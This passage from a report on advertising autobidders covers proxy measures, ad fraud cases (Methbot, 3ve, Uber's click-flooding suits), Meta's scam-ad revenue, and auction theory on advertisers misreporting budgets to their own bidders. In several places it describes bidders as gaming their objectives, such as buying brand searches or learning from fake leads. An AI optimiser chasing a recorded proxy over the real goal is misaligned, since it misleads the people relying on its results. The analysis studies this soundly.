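Performance Max is the most plausible case of discovery, because it could learn to buy brand searches without being instructed to. It looks for cheap conversions across all of Google's services, and brand searches convert well, so it could find them unless the advertiser excludes them. Google hasn't published enough about the system to confirm this, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether buying those searches hurts the advertiser.

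Paying for Dana still counts as specification gaming, because the definition doesn't require the designers to be surprised. The recorded conversion is the bidder's goal, not something it gathers for later use, so the behaviour isn't instrumental.

### Is a biased measure good enough?

Advertisers have a practical reason to keep using recorded conversions. A bidder needs feedback every day, but an experiment takes weeks and requires withholding ads from people who might have bought because of them. A conversion count that is too high can still be useful, as long as it rises when sales caused by the ads rise.

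*Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) provides the broadest test of this defence, using 998 large randomised experiments on Meta from late 2019 and early 2020. The experiments measured 2,226 outcomes, from page visits to purchases. On average, last-click figures overstated the added conversions by a third. But the rank correlation between last-click figures and added conversions was 0.89, where 1 would mean that last-click figures put all the results in the right order. An advertiser who used last-click figures to decide whether a campaign was worth its cost would be wrong in 12% to 20% of cases.

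That is fairly good for such a crude rule, and the link held even though Meta's software had already optimised these campaigns, so it can withstand at least that much optimisation. But part of the high correlation probably comes from mixing outcomes, because page visits are far more common than purchases and will rank above them on either measure.

The error also varied a good deal between industries. In e-commerce, last-click figures were 1.2 times the true number and predicted it well. In travel they were twice the true number and predicted it so poorly that an advertiser would have done better to assume that every campaign achieved the average. Gordon and colleagues warn against applying their results to search ads. Someone who clicks on an ad while scrolling through Facebook may well have been persuaded by it, but someone who searches for a product usually wanted it already, as eBay's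 customers did.

This evidence is also limited because Gordon and colleagues compared whole campaigns, while a bidder chooses between people within a campaign. Last-click figures could correctly rank a shoe campaign against a hotel campaign and still misrank the people within each one.

An experiment with more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram comes closer to the bidder's choice. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2025) estimated what would happen if Meta could no longer use data from outside its own apps, such as purchases on a shop's website, to decide who sees an ad. The median cost of each added customer would rise by 31%, from $38.16 to $49.93. The study counted only customers who bought because of the ads, so recorded purchases must be helping Meta's system find a fair number of such people. In this setting,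 recorded purchases are a better guide than having no such data. The result doesn't show that they are as good a guide as lift would be, and in Yahoo's test they were much worse.

Gordon and colleagues propose keeping measures such as last-click figures and using experiments to correct them. Their model takes last-click figures and other facts about a campaign and predicts how many extra conversions the campaign produced per dollar. It explained 88% of the variation between campaigns, compared with 19% for last-click figures alone. Few advertisers could run enough experiments to match this, since the model explained only 37% when trained on 50 experiments. Amazon uses a version of the model to calibrate its own attribution system.

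The correction also goes out of date. In a comparison with smaller training sets, a model trained on 2019 campaigns explained about 60% of the variation in 2020, against 81% for one trained on 2020 campaigns. Gordon and colleagues tested their model as a way to judge finished campaigns, and making it a bidder's objective would be riskier. The bidder would favour whatever the model overrates, and the platform would have to keep running new experiments to identify those errors.

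## What happens when fraudsters fake the measure?

Most of the conversions discussed so far were real, even when the ads had not caused them. Fraudsters can also fill the record with conversions that never happened. An autobidder that learns from the record may then spend more on the fraudsters' traffic.

### How fake leads could retrain a bidder

Suppose a roofing company advertises for leads, meaning people who fill in a form to ask for a quote. It sets a target CPA of $20 and counts every completed form as a conversion. A fraudster owns a puzzle app that sells ad space and earns money for each click. The loop would run like this:

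1. A bot in the app clicks the company's ad and fills in the form with a made-up name.
2. Tracking code on the company's website records a conversion.
3. The next time the prediction model updates, it raises its estimate for clicks from that app and others like it.
4. The autobidder bids more for this traffic and wins more of it.
5. The fraudster collects the money and sends more bots.

Say a click in the app costs 50 cents, and the model initially predicts that 2.5% of clicks will produce a lead. With a target of $20 per lead, a click is worth 50 cents, barely enough to win the auction. If bots fill in the form after one click in ten, the model's estimate rises to 10%, and the estimated value of a click rises to $2. At the old price of 50 cents a click, each fake lead costs $5. Real leads come from a news site where a click costs 80 cents and 2% of clicks produce a lead, so each one costs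 $40.

The table shows the best plan for a value maximiser with a budget of $1,400 a week, as the fraudster supplies more fake leads.

| Fake leads bought | Real leads bought | Total spent | Reported cost per lead | Cost per real lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $0 | No leads | No real leads |
| 20 | 15 | $700 | $20.00 | $46.67 |
| 40 | 30 | $1,400 | $20.00 | $46.67 |
| 120 | 20 | $1,400 | $10.00 | $70.00 |
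| 200 | 10 | $1,400 | $6.67 | $140.00 |
| 280 | 0 | $1,400 | $5.00 | No real leads |

Without fraud, the bidder buys nothing, because real leads cost twice the target. The first fake leads lower the average cost per lead, which lets the bidder buy real ones as well, so the company may think its campaign has started to work. When the average is exactly $20, four in every seven leads are fake. Once the bidder is spending its whole budget, every eight extra fakes replace one real lead, which makes the campaign worse but lowers the reported cost per lead.

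A roofing company would probably notice when its sales staff rang the numbers. One that counted newsletter sign-ups might not.

### Methbot and 3ve

Between September 2014 and December 2016, Aleksandr Zhukov ran an advertising network that was supposed to place ads, mostly video, on publishers' websites. Instead, he rented more than 2,000 servers and programmed them to load the ads on blank pages. The scheme, known as Methbot, passed these off as pages from more than 6,000 publishers, including *The New York Times*. According to *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Digital Advertising Fraud*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office in Brooklyn, the bots moved a fake mouse, stopped videos partway through and appeared to be signed in to Facebook. Zhukov also leased more than 765,000 internet addresses and registered them under the names of big American internet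 providers to make the servers look like home computers.

Companies paid more than $7 million for ads that nobody saw. A jury convicted Zhukov of wire fraud, money laundering and conspiracy in May 2021. That November, a federal judge sentenced him to 10 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $3.8 million.

The operators of 3ve, which ran from December 2015 to October 2018, used ordinary people's computers instead of rented servers. *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*, the prosecutors' 2018 announcement, alleges that they had access to more than 1.7 million computers infected with malware. Hidden browsers on these computers loaded ads on fake pages without the owners' knowledge, and businesses paid more than $29 million for the false views. The operators also checked whether security companies had flagged a computer for fraud.

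Two of the defendants, Sergey Ovsyannikov and Yevgeniy Timchenko, later pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy and related charges. The scheme's leader agreed to give up more than $8 million held in Swiss bank accounts, according to *Two Kazakh Cybercriminals Plead Guilty*, also from the prosecutors.

Both schemes faked views, not conversions. A bidder instructed to buy cheap video views would have bought from Methbot without any retraining, because the bots generated what it counted as views. The prosecutors' announcements describe the false views and the payments for them, but not how any bidding software responded.

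### Taking credit for Uber's installs

In Uber's disputes with its ad networks, many of the app installs were real, and the alleged fraud was that networks took credit for installs they hadn't caused. The networks earned credit under last-click attribution, which assigns each install to the last ad click reported before it. Click flooding exploits this rule by reporting huge numbers of clicks that never happened. Suppose a network reports a fake click from each of a million phones, and 3,000 of their owners were going to install the app that week anyway. The network can claim up to 3,000 installs without showing anyone an ad.

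Phunware, a mobile advertising company, sued Uber in 2017 over about $3 million in unpaid invoices, and Uber countersued. According to AdExchanger's *Inside Uber's Fraud Suit Against Phunware*, Uber alleged that the scheme cost $17 million and that two Phunware employees had investigated and found that click flooding produced most of the installs credited to Phunware. Uber also alleged that much of the traffic came from pages that sent people to an app store without a click, and that Phunware's scripts filled in its placement reports with app names picked at random from a list.

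In August 2020 the court struck out Phunware's complaint and its defence as a sanction, without weighing these claims at trial. Reed Smith (2021), the law firm that represented Uber, says this was because Phunware had destroyed evidence, including logs of where it had placed Uber's ads. Uber then settled with Phunware and four individuals for $6 million. In Phunware's *Settlement Agreement and Mutual General Release* (2020), all of them deny wrongdoing.

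In 2019 Uber sued five more networks, which it said had received $70 million between 2015 and 2017. AdExchanger's *Is Uber's New Ad Fraud Lawsuit Futile Or Game Changing?* describes some of the evidence. YouAppi, one of the networks, reported 55,430 clicks a day from a flashlight app with 54,735 daily users. Two other defendants said they had bought most of their ads through exchanges such as MoPub, but MoPub told Uber it knew of no such purchases.

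The best evidence came when Uber suspended the campaign in March 2017. Total installs barely fell, because installs credited to no ad rose by almost exactly as much as installs credited to ads dropped. Uber had no comparison group, so something else could have raised demand at the same time, but the close match makes that unlikely.

Taptica's parent company settled the claims against it for $1.7 million, also with no court finding of wrongdoing, according to Alliance News' *Tremor To Pay USD1.7 Million To Settle Uber Lawsuit* (2020). YouAppi argued in a court filing that it had neither produced the placement reports nor decided which ads got credit.

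### Did the bidders learn from the fakes?

The criminal cases are good evidence that people fake ad views on a large scale, and Uber's cases are weaker evidence that they fake clicks to claim credit. None of these cases documents the third and fourth steps of the loop, in which a bidder learns from false conversions and buys more of them. Proving those steps would require either a platform's logs of the model's estimates and bids before and after the fakes arrived, or an experiment that fed a bidder false conversions from one source and tracked its spending.

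The loop is still likely wherever such fakes get through, because a prediction model can't distinguish false records from true ones unless its other data shows which are fake.

In Uber's case, the feedback loop may have worked through people's decisions. Eric Seufert, who edits a trade publication on mobile advertising, told AdExchanger that agencies come to depend on large numbers of cheap installs to keep their clients. The fraud researcher Augustine Fou partly blamed advertisers for demanding more installs than real people could supply. A manager who moves money to whichever network reports the cheapest installs makes the same mistake as the roofing company's bidder.

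That bidder's purchases count as specification gaming, but the fraudster tampered with the record and keeps the money. If the cheap leads persuaded the company to raise its budget, the bidder would have more to spend, but nothing in its training would have taught it to seek a larger budget. Zhukov, by contrast, planned a scheme that targeted bidders, hired programmers to carry it out and called himself the "king of fraud".

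### Meta charges suspected scammers more

Fraudsters also buy ads through autobidders. A scammer can set a target cost per purchase just as a shoe shop can, and the software will look for people likely to pay. The conversions are real and the bidder does what its advertiser wants, but the scam harms people who see the ads.

Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* (2025) drew on internal Meta documents from 2021 to 2025. In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta's users saw an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, according to one document, and such ads brought in about $7 billion a year, according to another.

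Meta's software estimates the chance that each advertiser is a fraudster, but the company bans advertisers only if the estimate is at least 95%. Since 2024, it has charged other likely scammers more to win an auction, a policy it calls "penalty bids". Reuters does not give the exact formula, but a simplified second-price auction shows how a penalty could affect revenue. Suppose a suspected scammer bids 10 cents and a shop bids 7 cents.

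| Penalty subtracted from the scammer's bid | Winner | Price paid to Meta |
|---|---|---|
| None | Scammer | 7 cents |
| 2 cents | Scammer | 9 cents |
| 4 cents | Shop | 6 cents |

A small penalty leaves the scam ad running and earns Meta more from it, while a larger one blocks the ad and costs Meta money. Even in the last row, the scammer's losing bid may raise the price the shop pays.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the penalties were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. If so, the penalties were not simply a way to make more money. Stone also called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

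The 95% threshold is harder to defend because, if the software's estimates are accurate, nine out of ten advertisers with a score of 90% are fraudsters, and Meta still sells to them. A lower threshold would stop more scams but also block more honest businesses, since four out of ten advertisers with a score of 60% would be innocent. According to the documents, in the first half of 2025 Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking action that would cost the company more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

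Reuters also found something close to the feedback loop, but with real clicks. According to the documents, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system chooses ads to match their interests. This can happen even if the system does not distinguish an interest in investing from a weakness for investment scams.

Some of the advertisers operated on a large scale. Four campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had been bringing it $67 million a month, according to Reuters. The County of Santa Clara's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) cites research by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, on 63 scam advertisers that spent $49 million on more than 150,000 political ads. Many of the ads used fake videos of politicians to sell nonexistent government benefits. The complaint also cites an April 2026 report by the research group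 Reset Tech, which counted 22,320 pages advertising health scams. Facebook had removed 5,339 of them for breaking its advertising rules.

The Californian county sued Meta in May 2026. It argues that Meta should reject ads it considers likely scams, and that Meta profits from them through its auction in any case. Meta adds a quality score to each bid, so a $2 bid with a $2 score beats a $3 bid with a 50-cent score. The county reasons that a low score makes scammers pay more, while a high score gets their ads shown to more people. This overlooks the chance that a low enough score could keep them from winning. The complaint also relies heavily on Reuters for its account of Meta's conduct, so it does not independently confirm Reuters' reporting.

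Identity checks might work better than penalties. The complaint, again citing Reuters, says Meta calculated that verifying every advertiser would reduce scams but cost about $2 billion and nearly 5% of its revenue. In 2024, 55% of Meta's ad revenue came from verified advertisers.

In October 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads. *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements* (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office) alleges that Meta's targeting and optimisation tools helped advertisers find the people most likely to respond to fraud, including the elderly. *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports that Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in the past year.

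Private plaintiffs have had mixed results. Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reports that a federal judge dismissed a proposed class action against Meta over investment scams because federal securities law barred its state-law claims. The Consumer Federation of America is contesting Meta's claim to immunity under Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what others post, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026).

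### What the defences cost

An advertiser can start with checks like Uber's, comparing an app's reported clicks with its number of users or asking an exchange whether a purchase took place. These checks are inexpensive, but they mostly catch careless fraudsters. If YouAppi had reported 5,000 clicks a day from the flashlight app, that would have looked plausible. Lists of known bots also help, though 3ve's operators checked whether their machines had been flagged and could presumably stop using those that had.

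The roofing company could also count a lead only after its staff have spoken to the person. Fake leads would then be worth nothing to the bidder. But if the target stayed at $20, the bidder would also stop buying real leads, which cost $40. The company would have to double its target, and its $1,400 would buy 35 leads a week. A marketing manager whose bonus depends on the reported cost per lead might dislike the change.

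Counting only completed sales is safer still, since a fraudster can fill in a form for almost nothing, while faking a sale would mean paying for a roof. But if one real lead in ten becomes a sale, the bidder would have only three or four conversions a week to learn from.

Delaying credit for, say, two weeks gives the company time to find false phone numbers and cancelled orders. But the bidder would then always be using two-week-old information, so it would keep buying ads on a site whose visitors had stopped converting and would be slow to discover a good new one.

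Neither a delay nor a quality check would stop click flooding. The people who install the app are real, and they may be excellent customers because they wanted it without seeing an ad. Feeding their later purchases back to the bidder could make the fraudulent network look even better.

A holdout test, such as eBay's regional experiment, can expose click flooding because the installs continue without the ads. But the test has to measure something the fraudster can't fake. If the roofing company gets 200 fake leads and 10 real ones a week from its ads, turning off the ads would remove all 210. If the company counted forms, it would credit the ads with all 210 leads, so it should count roofs sold instead.

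Advertisers forgo some sales when they run holdout tests, and the tests can also miss small effects. Suppose a national retailer turns off one network's ads in half the country, and each half would normally produce 5,000 sales during the test. Chance alone would typically make the two totals differ by about 100, or 2%. If the network claims credit for 1% of sales, the retailer would need a much longer test to find out whether the network's ads caused any of those sales.

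## Can advertisers gain by misinforming their own bidder?

An advertiser with $20 to spend could gain by telling its autobidder that it has only $10. A bidder with less money would be expected to win less, but rival bidders react to the bids they face, so the false report can change their bids in the advertiser's favour.

Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, treat this as a game in two stages. Advertisers first report a budget or a target CPA to their autobidders. The autobidders then bid against each other until they reach an equilibrium, where none of them can win more value within its reported limit by changing its own bids. An auction is auto-bidding incentive compatible if no advertiser can gain from a false report. For budgets, this means

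*V*(*B*; *B*) ≥ *V*(*B*′; *B*)

where *V*(*B*′; *B*) is the value won by an advertiser that has a budget of *B* and reports *B*′. If it spends more than *B*, the value counts as minus infinity. The inequality must hold for every *B*′, whichever equilibrium follows each report.

This is a stronger requirement than ordinary truthfulness. In a single second-price auction, Ann can't gain by changing her bid while Ben's bid stays the same, but when she changes her reported budget, Ben's bids can change too.

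### Ann halves her budget

Alimohammadi and colleagues give an example with two advertisers and four second-price auctions. Ann has $20 and Ben has $49. Each autobidder bids a fixed amount per point of value, called its bid multiplier, on all four impressions. The table shows their bids in one equilibrium where Ann reports $20 and one where she reports $10.

| Impression | Value to Ann (points) | Value to Ben (points) | Ann's bid ($20 report) | Ben's bid ($20 report) | Ann's bid ($10 report) | Ben's bid ($10 report) |
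|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.1 | 1 | $1.47 | $0.91 | $2.10 | $0.22 |
| Second | 40 | 20 | $28.00 | $18.20 | $40.00 | $4.35 |
| Third | 30 | 25 | $21.00 | $22.75 | $30.00 | $5.43 |
| Fourth | 20 | 100 | $14.00 | $91.00 | $20.00 | $21.74 |

With the true report, Ann's bidder offers 70 cents a point and Ben's offers 91 cents. Ann wins the first two impressions, worth 42.1 points, for $19.11. Ben wins the other two for $35. Both are within budget, but neither can afford another impression. If Ann's bidder raised its offer, it would next win the third impression, bringing her bill to $41.86. If Ben's bidder raised its offer, it would next win the second, bringing his bill to $63.

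With the false report, Ann's bidder offers $1 a point and Ben's offers about 22 cents. Ann wins the first three impressions, worth 72.1 points, for exactly $10, and Ben wins the fourth for $20. Adding the fourth would bring Ann's bill to $31.74. Adding the third would bring Ben's to $50, a dollar more than he has. (The paper once prints Ben's budget as 40 and in places misstates who wins which impressions, but its calculations match these figures.)

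Ann could have won the same three impressions with a true report. In one equilibrium under that report, her bidder offers $1 a point and Ben's offers 40 cents, and she wins them for $18.40. But a true report can also lead to a bad outcome for her, which she avoids by reporting falsely.

To see why, suppose Ann reports $10 and wins only the first two impressions. She can afford them only if Ben offers no more than about 48 cents a point. At that rate, Ben wins the third impression only if Ann offers less than 40 cents. But then he could buy the last three impressions for under $36, so his bidder would raise its offer and take the second impression from Ann.

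The example depends on two restrictions. If Ben's software could bid separately on each impression, it would also buy the first one for $1.47 and break the truthful equilibrium. And Ann's false report guarantees the good outcome only if no bidder can offer more than $1 a point. If Ben's bidder offered $1.10 and Ann's offered 54 cents, Ann would win only the first impression. That outcome is an equilibrium whether she reports $10 or $20.

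### Which auctions reward a false report?

Alimohammadi and colleagues prove more general results by modelling a market with so many impressions that no single one matters. In this model, second-price auctions can reward false reports of both budgets and targets. So can any truthful auction, even a randomised one, that always sells the impression, treats bidders alike and gives the same result when all bids double.

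First-price auctions also fail to stop advertisers from gaining by lying if the autobidders bid optimally. In this model, an optimal autobidder bids just enough to beat the highest rival on impressions that are good value and skips the rest. The winner then pays what it would have paid in a second-price auction, so advertisers have the same reasons to lie.

First-price auctions pass this test if every autobidder must use a single multiplier. The only equilibrium is then the one in which every multiplier is as high as the advertisers' limits allow. If Ann reports a larger budget, the old multipliers are still affordable, so none of them falls. Each rival now pays at least as much per point as before and has no more money to spend, so only Ann can win more.

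Suppose the third impression in the four-impression market stands for many similar ones, so Ann and Ben can share it. With first-price auctions and single multipliers, Ann wins about 55.7 points if she reports $20 and 42.1 if she reports $10.

But bidding with a single multiplier wastes money in a first-price auction. In the $20 case, Ann pays $14.37 for the second impression, although Ben bids only $8.62. Alimohammadi and colleagues warn that advertisers could get around the restriction by splitting their campaigns. If Ann put the first two impressions in a campaign with a low target and the third in one with a higher target, she could win all three for just under $20, at least until Ben's bidder responded.

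Advertisers may seldom gain much by lying. Alimohammadi and colleagues find conditions under which neither of two advertisers can benefit from a false report. These conditions roughly require both to value the same impressions highly. They conclude that advertisers have little temptation to lie when competition is intense for every impression. Ann and Ben are far from this case, since the fourth impression is worth five times as much to Ben as to Ann.

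### Pessimists and optimists

The inequality must hold for every equilibrium, so it compares the worst outcome of telling the truth with the best outcome of lying. An auction can therefore fail this test even when the truthful and false reports lead to the same set of possible outcomes. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (Liaw and Zhu, 2025) proposes two fairer comparisons. A risk-averse advertiser compares the worst outcomes of the two reports, and an optimistic one compares the best.

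They prove that second-price auctions pass both tests when advertisers have target CPAs and might report a stricter target than their real one. If each bidder must use a single multiplier, the proof covers only two advertisers.

The theorems don't cover budgets, so they don't rule out Ann gaining from a false one. With offers capped at $1 a point, her worst outcome is 42.1 points if she tells the truth and 72.1 if she lies, so a risk-averse Ann would lie. Her best outcome is 72.1 points either way, so an optimistic Ann would have no reason to lie.

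A stricter target can't give her the same protection. In another example from Alimohammadi and colleagues, an advertiser willing to pay 60 cents a point can end up with 40 points if she reports that target truthfully, but can win 70 by reporting 40 cents. They describe the 70-point outcome as the only one possible after the false report, but their proof assumes that neither bidder offers less than $1 a point. Without that assumption, her bidder could offer 40 cents while its rival offers $1.70. She would then win nothing, and neither bidder could improve its result.

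Some of these bad outcomes may never happen, because for markets with more than two advertisers, Liaw and Zhu's proof uses equilibria in which winners bid unlimited amounts because they pay only the next-highest bid. An advertiser that expects its rivals to bid more sensibly might still find a false target worthwhile.

### Lying to a bidder that learns

Bidders that are still learning can give advertisers another reason to lie. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, studied profit-seeking users who tell a software agent how much they value an impression. The agent is designed to minimise regret, which is the difference between its total profit and what the best fixed bid would have earned. It scores every possible bid and increasingly uses the bids that would have done well.

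In one simulation, two such agents competed in second-price auctions with values of $1 and 50 cents. The first agent learned to bid above 50 cents and won almost every time. The second earned nothing no matter what it bid, so it did not learn to favour 50 cents over 10 cents, and its bids stayed spread between zero and 50 cents. Because those bids set the price, the winner paid only about 27 cents on average.

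A user who values the impression at 40 cents could take advantage of this. If she reports her true value against a rival who values the impression at 50 cents, her agent always loses. If she reports $1, her agent nearly always wins and pays about 27 cents, for a profit of roughly 13 cents per auction.

The trick doesn't work in first-price auctions. The high-value agent tries to bid as little as possible, but whenever it bids below 50 cents, the other agent can profit by outbidding it. So the price stays near 50 cents, and the user who reported $1 would lose about 10 cents each time she won. Kolumbus and Nisan prove this for two agents that use learning algorithms from a broad class, as long as their bids settle into a stable pattern.

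When several users lie, they can all end up worse off. In Kolumbus and Nisan's *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), two firms use agents to decide how much of a product to make. The price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs 1/2 to produce. If both firms report this cost honestly, each earns 1/36. If only one reports a cost of 3/8, its agent produces more, the rival's agent cuts back, and the lying firm's profit rises to 1/32. If both misreport to maximize their own profit, each reports 2/5 and earns only 1/50.

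These agents never try to punish or reward each other. The user's agent only follows its learning rule, so the user has to foresee how a rival's agent will react. Ann has to do the same with Ben's. Her false report changes Ben's bids to her benefit, and acting on rivals was one of the signs of resource grabbing. But Ann made the plan, and her autobidder only works within the limit she gave it.

### Choosing a budget strategically

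Calling a report false assumes that the advertiser has a true budget or target, which is often doubtful. Take the shop whose value-maximising bidder bought 100 profitable sales and then another 50 at a loss. A budget of $500 would have paid for only the profitable ones. The shop may have much more than $500 in the bank, but it would be setting that budget to get the result it wants.

Feng, Lucier and Slivkins (2023), in *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World*, analyse a market where every advertiser gives its autobidder whatever budget and maximum bid suit it. The autobidders then compete in first-price auctions, each using a single multiplier. If the advertisers settle on choices that none wants to change, liquid welfare (what they would be willing to pay for the ads they receive) is at least half the best achievable. If they choose at random between several options,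 the guarantee falls to a quarter.

The damage is limited partly because taking nearly all the impressions becomes very expensive. Suppose two advertisers compete for one type of impression with no maximum bids, and the first sets a budget of $1. Since they share the impressions in proportion to their budgets, the second needs $9 to get 90% of them and $99 to get 99%. Going from 90% to 99% raises its average price per impression tenfold and gets it only a tenth more impressions.

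Feng and colleagues also find that these guarantees depend on letting advertisers set budgets. If they can set only maximum bids, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of advertisers. A maximum bid limits the price of each impression, but an advertiser that doesn't know how its rivals will bid could still win far more impressions than it wants to pay for.

### Lies that correct the bidder

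Some false reports help the advertiser even if no rival changes its bids. *Incentive Mechanism Design for ROI-constrained Auto-bidding* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple system that bids the advertiser's target CPA in every auction. An advertiser with a target of 4 faces a top rival bid of 5 in one auction and 1 in another. If it reports 4, it wins one conversion for 1. If it reports a little more than 5, it wins both for a total of 6, or 3 each, which is still below its real target. A better autobidder would have raised its own bids, so the advertiser is making up for a weakness in the software.

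Google's August 2026 bidding change creates a similar incentive in a live system. The new bidder aims for the advertiser's target even when it could buy conversions for less, so an advertiser with a tight budget can win more conversions by entering a target below what it is willing to pay. This counts as a profitable misreport under the formal definition, although Google recommends it and nobody is deceived.

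### Evidence from advertising markets

The evidence that advertisers could gain by manipulating rival bidders comes mainly from models. Li and Tang (2022), in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, construct a second-price market where an advertiser wins more by setting a stricter target CPA. The gain comes from a chain reaction among four advertisers, who could be called Ann, Ben, Cal and Deb:

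1. Ann lowers her target, so her bidder lowers its bids.
2. Ben has been sharing one group of impressions with Ann and can't afford to take all of them, so his bidder lowers its bids too. Cal's bidder follows.
3. Deb now pays less for impressions whose prices the other three set, so her bidder can afford to bid more.
4. Deb's higher bids raise Ben's and Cal's costs. Cal gives up some impressions to Ben, and Ben gives up part of the group he shares with Ann.

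Ben later takes back some of what he gave up, but Ann still finishes with more than she had at the start.

A real advertiser would have difficulty planning this. Ann would need to know her rivals' values and limits, which the platform has and she doesn't. Even with that information, Li and Tang prove that finding an approximate equilibrium in such markets is PPAD-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. In their simulated markets, an advertiser often won nothing in one equilibrium and a substantial amount in another. The gap seemed to shrink as more advertisers competed, but large, realistic markets were sensitive to changes in the predicted values.

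Real bidders may not reach an equilibrium. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026) cites research showing that bids may fail to converge even when an equilibrium exists. *Large-Scale Auto-bidding with Nash Equilibrium Constraints* (2025) reports that most current algorithms optimise for one advertiser and ignore how the other bidders' strategies will change. A false report could still alter rivals' bids, but the advertiser would have trouble predicting the result.

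Field data support some of the models' assumptions. Kolumbus and Nisan cite large auction datasets in which bids are mostly consistent with regret minimisation, and Li and Tang cite evidence from Google's ad exchange that advertisers have return targets. Neither finding shows that advertisers lie to their bidders or profit from doing so.

How far the second-price results apply depends on the auction format. In Li and Tang's model, advertisers have no reason to misstate their targets in first-price auctions with a single multiplier. Li and Tang note that Google's AdSense, which places ads on other companies' websites, moved to first-price auctions for content, video and games in November 2021 but kept its existing format for search and shopping.

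Researchers are also designing auctions that remove the incentive to misreport. Liu and Shen's *Auto-bidding with Budget and ROI Constrained Buyers* proposes a second-price system in which advertisers do best by reporting their budget and return target truthfully. *Mechanism Design via Market Clearing-Prices for Value Maximizers* (2026) addresses the same problem.

It would be difficult to find out how often advertisers misreport their limits, because a platform's logs contain only the limits they entered. A researcher would also need the advertisers' real limits, from internal budgets or interviews, and an experiment to test whether the false reports had gained them more than accurate ones would have.

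## Have deployed bidding systems manipulated auction rules?

Since the early 2000s, bidding systems have distorted the auctions they take part in, and in the best-documented cases people wrote the tactic into the code. Where software learned anything, it usually learned a number, such as how far to lower a bid on a given exchange, within a strategy engineers had already chosen. The most serious accusations concern Google, which ran a large exchange and also bid in it for advertisers.

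### Prices that climbed and crashed

Overture, a search advertising company that Yahoo bought in 2003, sold the links beside search results in ongoing first-price auctions. The highest bidder got the top position, and advertisers could change their bids at any time. Ostrovsky and Edelman's *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions* examines bids on 1,000 of Overture's top keywords from June 2002 to June 2003.

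Some of these advertisers used an early autobidder. They entered the most they would pay for a click, and the software raised their bids a cent at a time to reach the highest position available within that maximum. It lowered a bid whenever it could do so without losing the position.

Suppose Ann's maximum is 60 cents, Ben's is 80 cents and the minimum bid is 5 cents.

| Stage | Ann's bid | Ben's bid | Top position |
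|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 cents | 6 cents | Ben |
| Ann's software outbids Ben | 7 cents | 6 cents | Ann |
| Ben's software outbids Ann | 7 cents | 8 cents | Ben |
| Many small raises later | 59 cents | 60 cents | Ben |
| Ann's software gives up | 5 cents | 60 cents | Ben |
| Ben's software cuts his bid | 5 cents | 6 cents | Ben |

The cycle then repeats. If each step of the climb lasts the same amount of time, the top bidder pays an average of 33 cents a click. Ben values the top position more, so in a second-price auction with honest bids he would always keep it and would pay 60 cents a click. Here he holds it only about half the time.

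Ostrovsky and Edelman found this sawtooth pattern for most keywords and most of the year, but its cost to Overture is less clear. They took each advertiser's highest bid in a week as its value for a click, then calculated what Overture would have earned from a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, which extends the second-price idea to several positions so that honest bidding is again the best strategy. On keywords with an average of at least ten bidders, revenue would have been 7% or 9% higher, depending on how the keywords are weighted. But when all keywords are included, the average keyword would have earned about a third less.

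These estimates are probably too low, since an advertiser may never have bid its full value. Ostrovsky and Edelman also think the crowded keywords are the better guide, because competition for valuable keywords was growing. Still, the data don't show that the cycles cost Overture money on every keyword.

The autobidder had one rule for raising bids and another for lowering them, and competition between two copies of it was enough to produce the sawtooth. The software did not learn, and when Ann's copy let the price crash, it was not doing so to get cheaper clicks later.

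By 2005, Yahoo and Google both used versions of the second-price auction, but the top ads still changed quickly. Ostrovsky and Edelman checked ten search terms about every seven minutes for nearly two weeks. The median ad kept the top position for 14 minutes. On Yahoo, two websites about mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, swapped places 14 times in less than three hours.

Ostrovsky and Edelman suspected bidding robots but couldn't see the bids, and they acknowledged that the cause could be technical. Budget pacing is one possible technical cause, because an ad that skips some auctions to save money disappears from the top and comes back a few minutes later.

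### Bids placed to drain a rival

Zhou and Lukose (2006), in *Vindictive Bidding in Keyword Auctions*, analysed how an advertiser in a search auction that sells several positions at once can drain a rival's budget by bidding slightly less than the rival.

In their example, there are two ad positions, and the top one gets twice as many clicks. Call the top two bidders Ann and Ben. Each bids what a click is worth to them, which is $1 for Ann and 50 cents for Ben, and a third advertiser bids 10 cents. Each winner pays the next-highest bid, so Ann pays 50 cents a click and Ben pays 10. If Ben raises his bid to 99 cents, he stays in second place and still pays 10 cents, but Ann's price rises to 99 cents and her profit per click falls from 50 cents to 1 cent.

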